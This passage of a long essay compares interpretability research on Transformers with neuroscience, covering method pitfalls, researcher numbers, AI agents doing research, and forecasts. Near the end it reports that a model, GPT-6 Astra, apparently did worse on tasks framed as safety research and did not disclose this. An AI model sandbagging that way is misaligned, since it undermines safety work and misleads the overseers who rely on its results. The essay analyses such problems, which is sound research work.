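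This is why Hilton's figure can be true even if most neurons have a good description. The two claims are about fractions of different things. Similarly, a biologist could know what every cell type in the body does and be unable to say why a patient is ill. Neuroscientists know what many of the worm's neurons respond to, for example, but still can't derive its behaviour.

The figure is too uncertain to treat as a measurement, but I expect any strict measure of coverage to give a very small number for the best models. That wouldn't put Transformer research far behind neuroscience, because neuroscientists would also score close to zero if they had to calculate an animal's behaviour from the properties of its neurons. Nanda told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's work was interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. That seems fair as long as the evidence is mostly about single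 neurons.

### Transformers and brains, grade by grade

The table compares the best results for each grade.

| Grade | Brains | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete for the worm, nearly so for the fly | Complete for any model whose weights are available |
| Mechanism | The nerve impulse, the pyloric rhythm, the fly's sense of heading and others | Induction heads, the choice of "Mary", closing quotation marks in a sparse model, graphs for some single prompts |
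| Prediction | 73% of explainable variance in the reliable half of mouse V1 neurons | Features that reproduce a research model's top prediction about half the time |
| Whole system | None | Modular addition |

Transformers win easily on wiring, because researchers get it for free.

Neuroscience still has more mechanisms that explain behaviour than Transformer research does. Its best ones hold across individual animals, while most Transformer circuits describe one task in one model. The gap is smaller than neuroscience's longer history would suggest, because its good mechanisms also concern simple behaviours. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) notes that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and that explaining them may require a new idea of what understanding is.

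To reach the prediction grade, researchers need a substitute for the Transformer that people can follow, because a copy would predict the original perfectly and explain nothing. Anthropic's researchers came part of the way with an 18-layer research model. When they replaced all its MLP blocks with transcoder features, its most likely next token stayed the same about half the time. But nobody can follow millions of features at once, and the researchers kept the original attention heads. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73% of the damage from ablating neurons by simulating the neurons' strong firings from short descriptions. This isn't comparable to the 73% for mouse V1, which measures something else, and they haven't shown that the descriptions could replace a whole layer. So I wouldn't say that Transformer research has reached this grade yet, though a successful test on one layer would come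 close.

Such a test would also have to check the inner workings, not just the output. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and his colleagues connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked realistically even though the wiring came from a different animal. A substitute for part of a Transformer could likewise produce the right tokens without working the way the original part does.

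## Can an explanation be shown to be right?

An explanation can reproduce what a system does and still be wrong about how the system works. Researchers can find out how far to trust a method by trying it on something they already understand completely. Nobody understands a brain that well, so two researchers tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip.

### Three video games on a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections in enough detail to simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, during which they could record every transistor at every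 moment. They treated the games as a neuroscientist would treat an animal's behaviours.

Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts the instruction needs, such as a unit that adds the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

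The lesion experiment disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. If the chip then failed to draw the first frame of a game, the transistor counted as necessary for that game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two and 186 each stopped only one. These 186 carry out simple functions such as addition, which any program can use, though someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. The results would probably be different for other games.

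Jonas and Kording then measured tuning curves, much as Hubel and Wiesel had measured how a neuron's response depends on the angle of a bar. They counted how often each transistor switched on at each brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses. But none of the five examples in the paper directly helps set a pixel's brightness, and their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

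Correlations were no more helpful. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but larger groups switched together in ways that independent transistors would not. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and hoped it would show how the neurons interact. Activity averaged over regions of the chip contained rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. A standard method for inferring influence from timing correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. Those signals are real, but they don't reveal how the chip executes an instruction.

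The experiment shows that complete, noise-free data isn't always enough, and that a method can produce familiar-looking results without finding the design. It doesn't show that experiments could never reveal the design, because Jonas and Kording used little of the control they had over the chip. They broke single transistors while the chip ran complicated programs. They point out that lesions would have been more informative if they had also controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one sum. They didn't try anything like activation patching. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could also have searched for them.

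Researchers who study networks can do all of this, so the failure on the chip is a weaker warning for them than for neuroscientists. But unlike chip engineers, they have no textbook listing the parts to look for.

### The same methods and the same traps

Most methods for studying Transformers have a counterpart in neuroscience, and they can mislead people in similar ways.

| In brains | In Transformers | What can go wrong |
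|---|---|---|
| Decoding from recordings | Probes | The information is there, but nothing uses it |
| Tuning curves | Texts that make a neuron fire | The preference is a side effect of something else |
| Lesions and silencing | Ablation | The damage disturbs other parts, or they make up for it |
| Stimulation | Steering | The intervention creates a state that never arises normally |

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe as essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a classifier on the activity in many small cubes (voxels) of a brain scan. Both methods can detect information that the system doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from both fields. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across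 much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models represent linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on what the probe detects.

Lesions have a different problem. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing a brain region also disrupts the circuits downstream, which can make the region look more important than it is. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but finches recover their song after losing the region permanently.

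In language models, self-repair often makes an ablated part look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right name. If later heads respond to its removal by adding 1.5 more, the logit falls by only 0.5, and the head looks a quarter as important as it is. The amount of repair varies between inputs, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction.

A finch has time to relearn, but a Transformer's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so self-repair has to happen within a single run. Researchers can therefore measure the missing 2 directly by holding the later heads at their original values, a control that isn't possible with the rest of a finch's brain.

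Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance, as in the finch. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen3 model questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions, and many researchers would count this as a discovery. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same whatever the country, so the model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, with no sign that they helped it choose one capital over another.

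Stimulation and steering can prove that a part can influence behaviour. For example, stimulating face-selective neurons affects how people and monkeys perceive faces, but the effect alone doesn't show what the neurons compute. Interventions in a network can also activate dormant pathways, which play no part in its normal operation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over whether one popular method had activated such pathways. The method's defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model.

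### How many explanations fit?

Méloux and colleagues also asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks so small that they could try every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to work this out, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

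The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer in every case. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of

85 × 535.8 ≈ 45,543

explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network, both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The problem grew with size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, counting by circuits.

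These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on up to four logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations.

However, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found rival circuits in GPT-2 too, using the sentences in which it has to choose "Mary" over "John". They divided the model into about 32,500 connections between its heads and MLP blocks. Then they searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone, and searched again with a penalty for reusing any of the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always preferred the right name. They had 96 connections in common, an overlap of

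96 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 96) = 4.1%

After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit. On other standard tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11%.

Chen and colleagues also proved that such circuits exist, assuming that the connections' contributions roughly add up. A hundred connections can form about 10^30 subsets, so some very different subsets must produce almost the same total. If the right name is ahead by a safe margin, the small difference between the totals doesn't change the answer.

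Chen and colleagues argue that the rival circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike in self-repair, where a backup part does little until another part fails. But their results leave some doubt, because removing either circuit from the model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing would achieve, even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still there. The few connections the circuits share may be essential, or the search may have assembled a working circuit from parts that the full model doesn't use in that way.

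The test was also easy to pass, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. In a comparison with a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by only 6% under this kind of test, but by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every token. The more of a model's behaviour an explanation has to account for, the fewer alternatives there seem to be. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits meaningful as examples of how the model can do the task, though not as the single mechanism behind it.

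Yavuz found similar redundancy among neurons in newer models. Goodfire had asked Qwen3-32B who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and removing 18 neurons changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced the same change in three smaller models by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which asked only who the main character is. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. The experiment also covered other two-step questions. Among those where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in the Qwen model, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, so some of the redundancy may only mean that the answer was easy to change.

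An exhaustive search was possible because there were only 12 neurons. GPT-2's 32,500 connections have about 10^9,800 subsets. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the problem's complexity, and say that listing all the circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable. Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts, which can find a small circuit that works but generally can't guarantee it's the smallest. Checking a proposed circuit is much easier. This limit hardly affects the comparison with neuroscience, where people accept the explanation of the crab's pyloric rhythm without proof that no shorter one exists.

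Very different circuits can also share one explanation, as they do in the crab, and something similar may be true of language models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training and across model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. Chen and colleagues compared the connections in their circuits and the layers they came from, so several of the circuits may still follow the same steps.

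### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights makes a good control, because any sign of learned structure in it must be false. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones.

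The likely reason is that text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything. But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few, a difference the usual score did not capture.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four types they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This fits Bushnaq's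 warning about the features that autoencoders miss.

The team also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing what the model represents, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. So a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

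Neuroscientists face the same question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) describes how a method related to the sparse autoencoder split the responses of dopamine neurons into two parts, one for an event's value and one for how much the event stands out. Ba then asks whether components found this way are the true ones.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem with tests of whole algorithms. Suppose researchers think that a model, before choosing "Mary", works out whether the repeated name was the first or second one mentioned. They train a map from the model's activations to this variable, then swap the variable's value between two sentences. If the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, the model appears to follow the algorithm.

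Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated map can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's steps itself. In experiments, the algorithm for choosing the name matched language models with random weights 100% of the time, although those models couldn't do the task. When the map had to be linear, only a fully trained model gave a close to perfect match.

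A successful match is therefore good evidence only if the map is simple. Researchers in both fields usually use linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this practice some support by reporting that nobody had found a pretrained language model in which a variable that affects behaviour was represented non-linearly. Hewitt's steering vectors are a possible exception, but he trained them for the purpose.

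### Five principles and a reply

In November 2026 Hu and colleagues proposed five principles for studying mechanisms in networks, based largely on problems that neuroscientists had already met:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, circuits or whole populations, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does.
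4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs, and reconsider the original choice if necessary.

They add that every conclusion depends on how researchers made their measurements. In Yavuz's experiment with capital cities, for example, two ways of replacing the same 12 neurons led to opposite conclusions.

For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues use an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in both halves of the brain kept up activity that predicted the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Each half could apparently keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Researchers who had silenced only one half at a time could easily have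 missed this.

The principles are sensible, and the fifth is particularly useful for judging rival circuits, because a retrained model may use the same algorithm with different parts. They are a guide to which questions to ask, but researchers still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

One reply to all these doubts is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only needs to predict what a system does and help people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

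This reply is stronger for networks than for brains, because researchers can test predictions about a network more precisely. Yavuz needed only one more set of replacements to show that the capital-city neurons carried no detectable information about the particular question. Researchers who suspect self-repair can freeze the later layers, and if they suspect a result is peculiar to one model, they can train another. A neuroscientist can't give every neuron in a finch's song region the exact activity it had during a different song, or raise the same finch again with only one thing changed.

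Even exact interventions resolve only the doubts that researchers test. Two explanations may predict the same behavior on every sentence researchers try but different behavior on a jailbreak that nobody has written yet. To learn what the model will do in that case, researchers have to find an input on which the explanations differ and run the model on it.

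## How much depends on the number of researchers

Every check on an explanation takes researchers' time, whether they are freezing later layers, retraining a model or searching for a rival circuit. Few people do this work, and neuroscience has something like a hundred times as many researchers. If the number of researchers explains much of the gap in results, hiring more people or using AI agents to do the same work could help close it.

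### Two fields of very different sizes

Nobody keeps an official count of interpretability researchers. In his 2025 interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin guessed that the field had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. A more systematic count from September 2025 listed AI safety organisations and estimated each one's full-time staff, mostly from its website. Ten had interpretability as their main subject, with about 120 staff in all, including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. Seven of the ten were founded in 2023 or 2024.

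The true number is higher, because the count put each organisation in a single category and so left out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also left out academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, but many were presumably visitors from other specialities. About 400 full-time researchers seems a fair guess for 2026.

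The Society for Neuroscience, the largest professional body in its field, had about 500 members soon after it was founded in 1969 and has about 35,000 today. Membership is an imperfect measure too, since it includes students and clinicians and leaves out many researchers outside North America.

If interpretability grew steadily from 10 people in 2020 to 400 in 2026, its total labour so far is about

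6 × (10 + 400) / 2 = 1,230 person-years

The society's members put in that much time in 13 days. Most of them don't study how circuits compute, but even if only one in ten does, those members need only about four months to match all the time ever spent on interpretability.

The budgets are similarly unequal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more than $10 billion a year on neuroscience, and the MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex cost roughly $100 million. Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish what they spend on interpretability. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. If each of 400 researchers costs half a million dollars a year, including computing, the field spends $200 million, or about 2% of the NIH figure. This is a rough guess, and heavy computing use could raise it a lot.

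### The argument for many more people

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described what he took Olah to believe after long discussions with him. Olah thought people could translate a powerful network into code they could read, although the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Many people concerned with AI safety doubted that anyone could understand such a network in detail. Olah thought people could do this if they were willing to inspect every neuron, because networks seemed to learn meaningful features. On this view, the main obstacle is the amount of work, so the number of researchers matters a great deal.

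Machine learning had many researchers in 2019, but most were trying to beat each other's benchmark scores. Olah wanted a large part of the field to catalogue the circuits in networks instead, and to build better models by finding out why the existing ones worked. Hubinger described two ways to bring this about. The first was to persuade machine learning researchers to switch, since interpretability offered easy discoveries and didn't require expensive computers. But universities hired and promoted people for record scores, so Olah had founded a journal, *Distill*, to give academic credit for good explanations. The second was to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and would find experiments on networks much easier.

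*Distill* stopped publishing new work in 2021, and machine learning researchers haven't moved into mechanistic interpretability in large numbers. Olah was still asking neuroscientists for help in 2026.

He also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak models have to rely on confused concepts. Beyond human level, he thought, their concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien to people, a difficulty that more researchers might not remove. Hubinger suspected that this was only a limit of unaided human readers and that people with AI assistance might keep up.

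The best-known recent call for more researchers is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field and said that it needed many more academics and independent researchers. Like Olah, he singled out neuroscientists. He acknowledged Anthropic's commercial interest and said that competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain an advantage from interpretability should invest in it too.

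Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. Its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for one short prompt. If a model has a million circuits and each takes three hours, then at 1,800 working hours a year the job comes to

1,000,000 × 3 / 1,800 ≈ 1,700 person-years

That is more labour for a single model than the whole field has done so far. It also assumes that every attempt succeeds, when only about a quarter did. Yet a workforce as large as the Society for Neuroscience's membership could finish in under three weeks. So if interpretability mainly meant reading one circuit after another, the shortage of people would explain its slow progress very well.

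Universities are starting to train more people. The University of Oxford will offer a course on interpretability for AI safety in early 2027, and its researchers are working on a handbook. The shortage of experienced researchers is harder to fix, because each can supervise only a few beginners properly. Some safety organisations have money to hire but turn away promising juniors because they have no one to train them.

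### The argument that interpretability takes too many

Critics object to the number of beginners in interpretability. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that the subject attracted too large a share of the people who wanted to make AI safe. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the nonprofit Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie thought students with a background in mathematics tended to choose the subject without asking what it was for, and admitted that he had sent too many people into it himself.

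He was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability, but he thought those who did might be passing up more useful work, especially at large companies. He wanted more people to work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, attacks that make models misbehave, and the technical side of regulation. He also thought people judged interpretability too generously. In 2023 other researchers had found powerful attacks on chatbots without explaining anything about the models' internals, and he suspected the same result would have caused far more excitement if it had come from interpretability.

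Segerie also worried that good interpretability would help companies build more powerful models sooner. According to Hubinger, Olah had accepted this risk in 2019 because he expected designing models deliberately to do more good than harm.

The ARENA figures are weaker evidence than they look. An ARENA organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that many students picked interpretability because they spent their days around people who worked on it. Still, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who strongly disagreed with the essay overall, thought its figures for juniors showed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

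Among full-time staff, the imbalance was much smaller two years later. Of the roughly 620 people working on technical AI safety in the 2025 count, 120, or about a fifth, were at interpretability organisations. Adding the teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI would raise that share somewhat. Whether that share is too high depends on how much good the same people would do elsewhere, and Segerie acknowledges that he doesn't argue much for his alternatives.

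He later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but he stood by the essay's priorities. His reason for hope has since weakened, because simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests in Google DeepMind's 2025 tests.

More recent critics have focused on what the researchers do. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe a growing concern that the field has expanded rapidly with little practical effect. They want the research judged by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability, and they don't think new methods are the main thing missing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set new priorities for similar reasons.

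Nanda, who led the change at Google DeepMind, doesn't want people to conclude that they should cut investment heavily. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of the field being an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance of it being a medium one. Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that even people who would rather improve models than stop to analyse them should hope that somebody else bets on analysis. This is a good reason to have some interpretability researchers, but we can't use it to work out how many are needed.

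Even if Segerie is right about all of this, more researchers could still bring faster progress on understanding Transformers, because his complaint is that they would do more for safety elsewhere. But the criticism does change how much labour goes into studying mechanisms. After the shift in priorities, not all of the 40 people at Anthropic are trying to explain how a network computes, so headcounts now overstate the effort behind that goal.

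### What neuroscience gained from growing

The Society for Neuroscience has about 70 times as many members as when it began, but this growth has helped some kinds of neuroscience work more than others.

Wiring maps have gained the most, though more from better tools than from more people. If three people worked full time on the worm for 15 years, they mapped

302 / 45 ≈ 6.7 neurons per person-year

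At that rate, the 166,691 neurons in the male fly map would have taken about 25,000 person-years. Proofreading the female map took 38.6 person-years, after software had traced the cells. The two totals leave out different things, and the fly map is less finished than the worm's, but even if the comparison is far off, software accounts for most of the saving. People still had to do the proofreading, and 155 of them could share it because each could correct a different cell.

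It is less clear how much adding researchers has helped neuroscience explain mechanisms. Hodgkin and Huxley worked as a pair, as did Hubel and Wiesel, when the field was tiny. Neuroscientists now study far more circuits at once, but explaining any one of them well still tends to take a decade or two. Faster progress, as on the fly's sense of heading, has usually come from new ways to record or control neurons. These examples may overstate what small teams can do, because people remember the pairs who succeeded, and those pairs relied on instruments and methods that others had developed.

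Money has helped least where nobody knew how to do the task. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about 600 million euros. Its founders wanted to simulate a whole human brain. The project produced useful atlases and software, but not the simulation.

New interpretability researchers should be productive sooner than new neuroscientists, since they can run an experiment on their first day and don't have to wait for a better microscope. That is a reason to hire more people for work that divides easily, such as describing neurons, repeating a circuit study on other models or checking others' results. Deciding what would make an explanation correct is more like the problem Hodgkin and Huxley faced, and a hundred extra people might not speed it up much.

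### Work that agents already do

AI agents are now taking over much of the work that divides easily. They already describe neurons and summarise circuits at a scale people could not match alone. Someone who spent ten minutes on each of the 8.6 million neurons that Neuronpedia made available in November 2026 would need about 800 working years. Cammarata sees this as a reason to return to studying networks directly, with agents running many experiments to test each explanation. The University of Oxford also highlights automated research assistants among the uses of interpretability in a survey its researchers published in November.

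People still choose most of the questions, decide what counts as an answer and notice when a tool's results are misleading. Cammarata, for example, had to look more closely at the Titanic neuron to find that his tool's result was wrong. An agent that applied the same tool to a million neurons would have repeated the mistake many times in results that looked thorough.

### Faster work and weak judgement

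The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from outside interpretability. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

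METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. These figures are very uncertain. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

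A doubling would be very valuable in interpretability, but it isn't clear that the figure carries over. Agents speed up some parts of a project more than others. If they make a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest has to wait for people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If half the work is coding and running experiments, and agents do it ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Readers raised this objection to a model by Kwa, a METR researcher, of how faster coding speeds up research. One described colleagues who could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Researchers can partly avoid the limit by choosing projects that need more coding and less thought, though these may not be the most important ones.

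Current models are weakest at judgement. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to people. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was at 65%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

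These results are compatible with METR's, because METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers. Interpretability has some tasks like that. For example, an agent can try thousands of descriptions of a neuron and keep the one that best predicts its activations. But a wrong explanation can easily score well on many of the field's tests. Sparse autoencoders have scored well on networks with random weights, and very different circuits can pass the same test in GPT-2. An agent that stops at its first good score would produce false explanations faster than people could check them. Stricter tests would therefore make every agent more useful, and designing them requires people with good judgement.

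So agents add most to the kind of labour that was already easiest to find. They are like a large intake of capable juniors in a field that already has too few senior people to supervise its juniors. This could change quickly if models improve at planning and criticising research as fast as they have improved at coding.

Even a capable agent may perform below its ability. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this. Much of interpretability is safety research, so researchers who rely on agents may have to give them the same task under a different description and compare the results, or redo a sample of the work themselves.

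## How long it might take

Few researchers have predicted when we will understand Transformers, and their predictions are about different goals. Some predicted when a tool would be able to find faults in a model, while others predicted when we would be able to explain fully how the model works.

### The dated forecasts

In April 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). This check-up would very probably reveal many kinds of problem in a leading model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems they found, and then scan it again. Amodei also said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

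Both forecasts are about diagnosis. A hospital scanner can find a tumour even though nobody can explain how the brain around it works, and an AI scanner could succeed without explaining many mechanisms. Amodei didn't think Anthropic was close to complete knowledge. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the company had found at most 3% of them.

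The 2027 goal is close enough to check progress towards it. Anthropic has made some: steering exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests had missed, and natural language autoencoders helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6. But in December 2026 Lindsey still described tools for monitoring a model's activations as something to improve, evaluate and deploy. It would be hard to argue today that interpretability detects most of a model's problems, or that it detects them reliably. The goal is also hard to score, because Amodei didn't say how to count a model's problems, and nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. Missing it by a year or two wouldn't refute the longer forecast, which still looks plausible.

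Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, made a bolder prediction in July 2025. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a host asked him when people would confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, and he answered that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". He thought this might require a new idea of what a model's basic units of computation are. He also joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong his predictions had been.

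Ho may have been right about the new idea. In the interview he said sparse autoencoders had mostly resolved superposition. Fifteen months later his colleague Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers should study a network's own neurons. But with two years left in Ho's forecast, Goodfire's best results still describe neurons one at a time, and ARC has only partly explained a network with 432 parameters. Ho also has a company to finance, as the host jokingly pointed out. If "all" means everything a large model does, his forecast will almost certainly prove wrong.

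Nanda, the best-known sceptic, gave nearly the same years as Amodei. In 2025 he agreed that people might come to understand AI models about as well as the human body in five or ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. Amodei's scanner would be compatible with that level of understanding, so both men could be right. Nanda gave no date for near-complete understanding. Lillicrap and Kording's argument implies that a compact explanation of a whole trained network may never come.

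Amodei's figure also appears in policy papers. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that AI companies project 5 to 10 years, while experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. The paper cites only Amodei's essay for the companies' projection, so this isn't a second forecast. His own forecasts already had the same gap, since he thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before his scanner. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another.

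Google DeepMind's post announcing that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering links to a prediction market on whether the post will rank among a website's top fifty of 2025. The market stood at 45%, but that figure doesn't measure how likely the post's view is to be correct.

### How sensitive the date is to growth

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that researchers can explain 0.01% of what a leading model does, which treats Hilton's upper limit as if it were a measurement. To reach 100%, they have to multiply coverage by 10,000, and since 2^13.3 ≈ 10,000, that takes about 13.3 doublings. If the amount they can explain doubles g times a year, and the amount there is to explain doubles m times a year, then

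years = 13.3 / (g − m)

| Doublings a year in what researchers can explain | If the model stays the same | If models' content doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 8.9 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5.3 years |

The job could be finished in 2031 or in 2053, counting from December 2026. If models grow as fast as researchers' knowledge of them, it will never be finished. A mistake in the starting figure matters less, because a true coverage of 0.001% would add only 3.3 doublings. Coverage would have to double about every eight weeks until the end of 2028 for Ho's forecast to come true.

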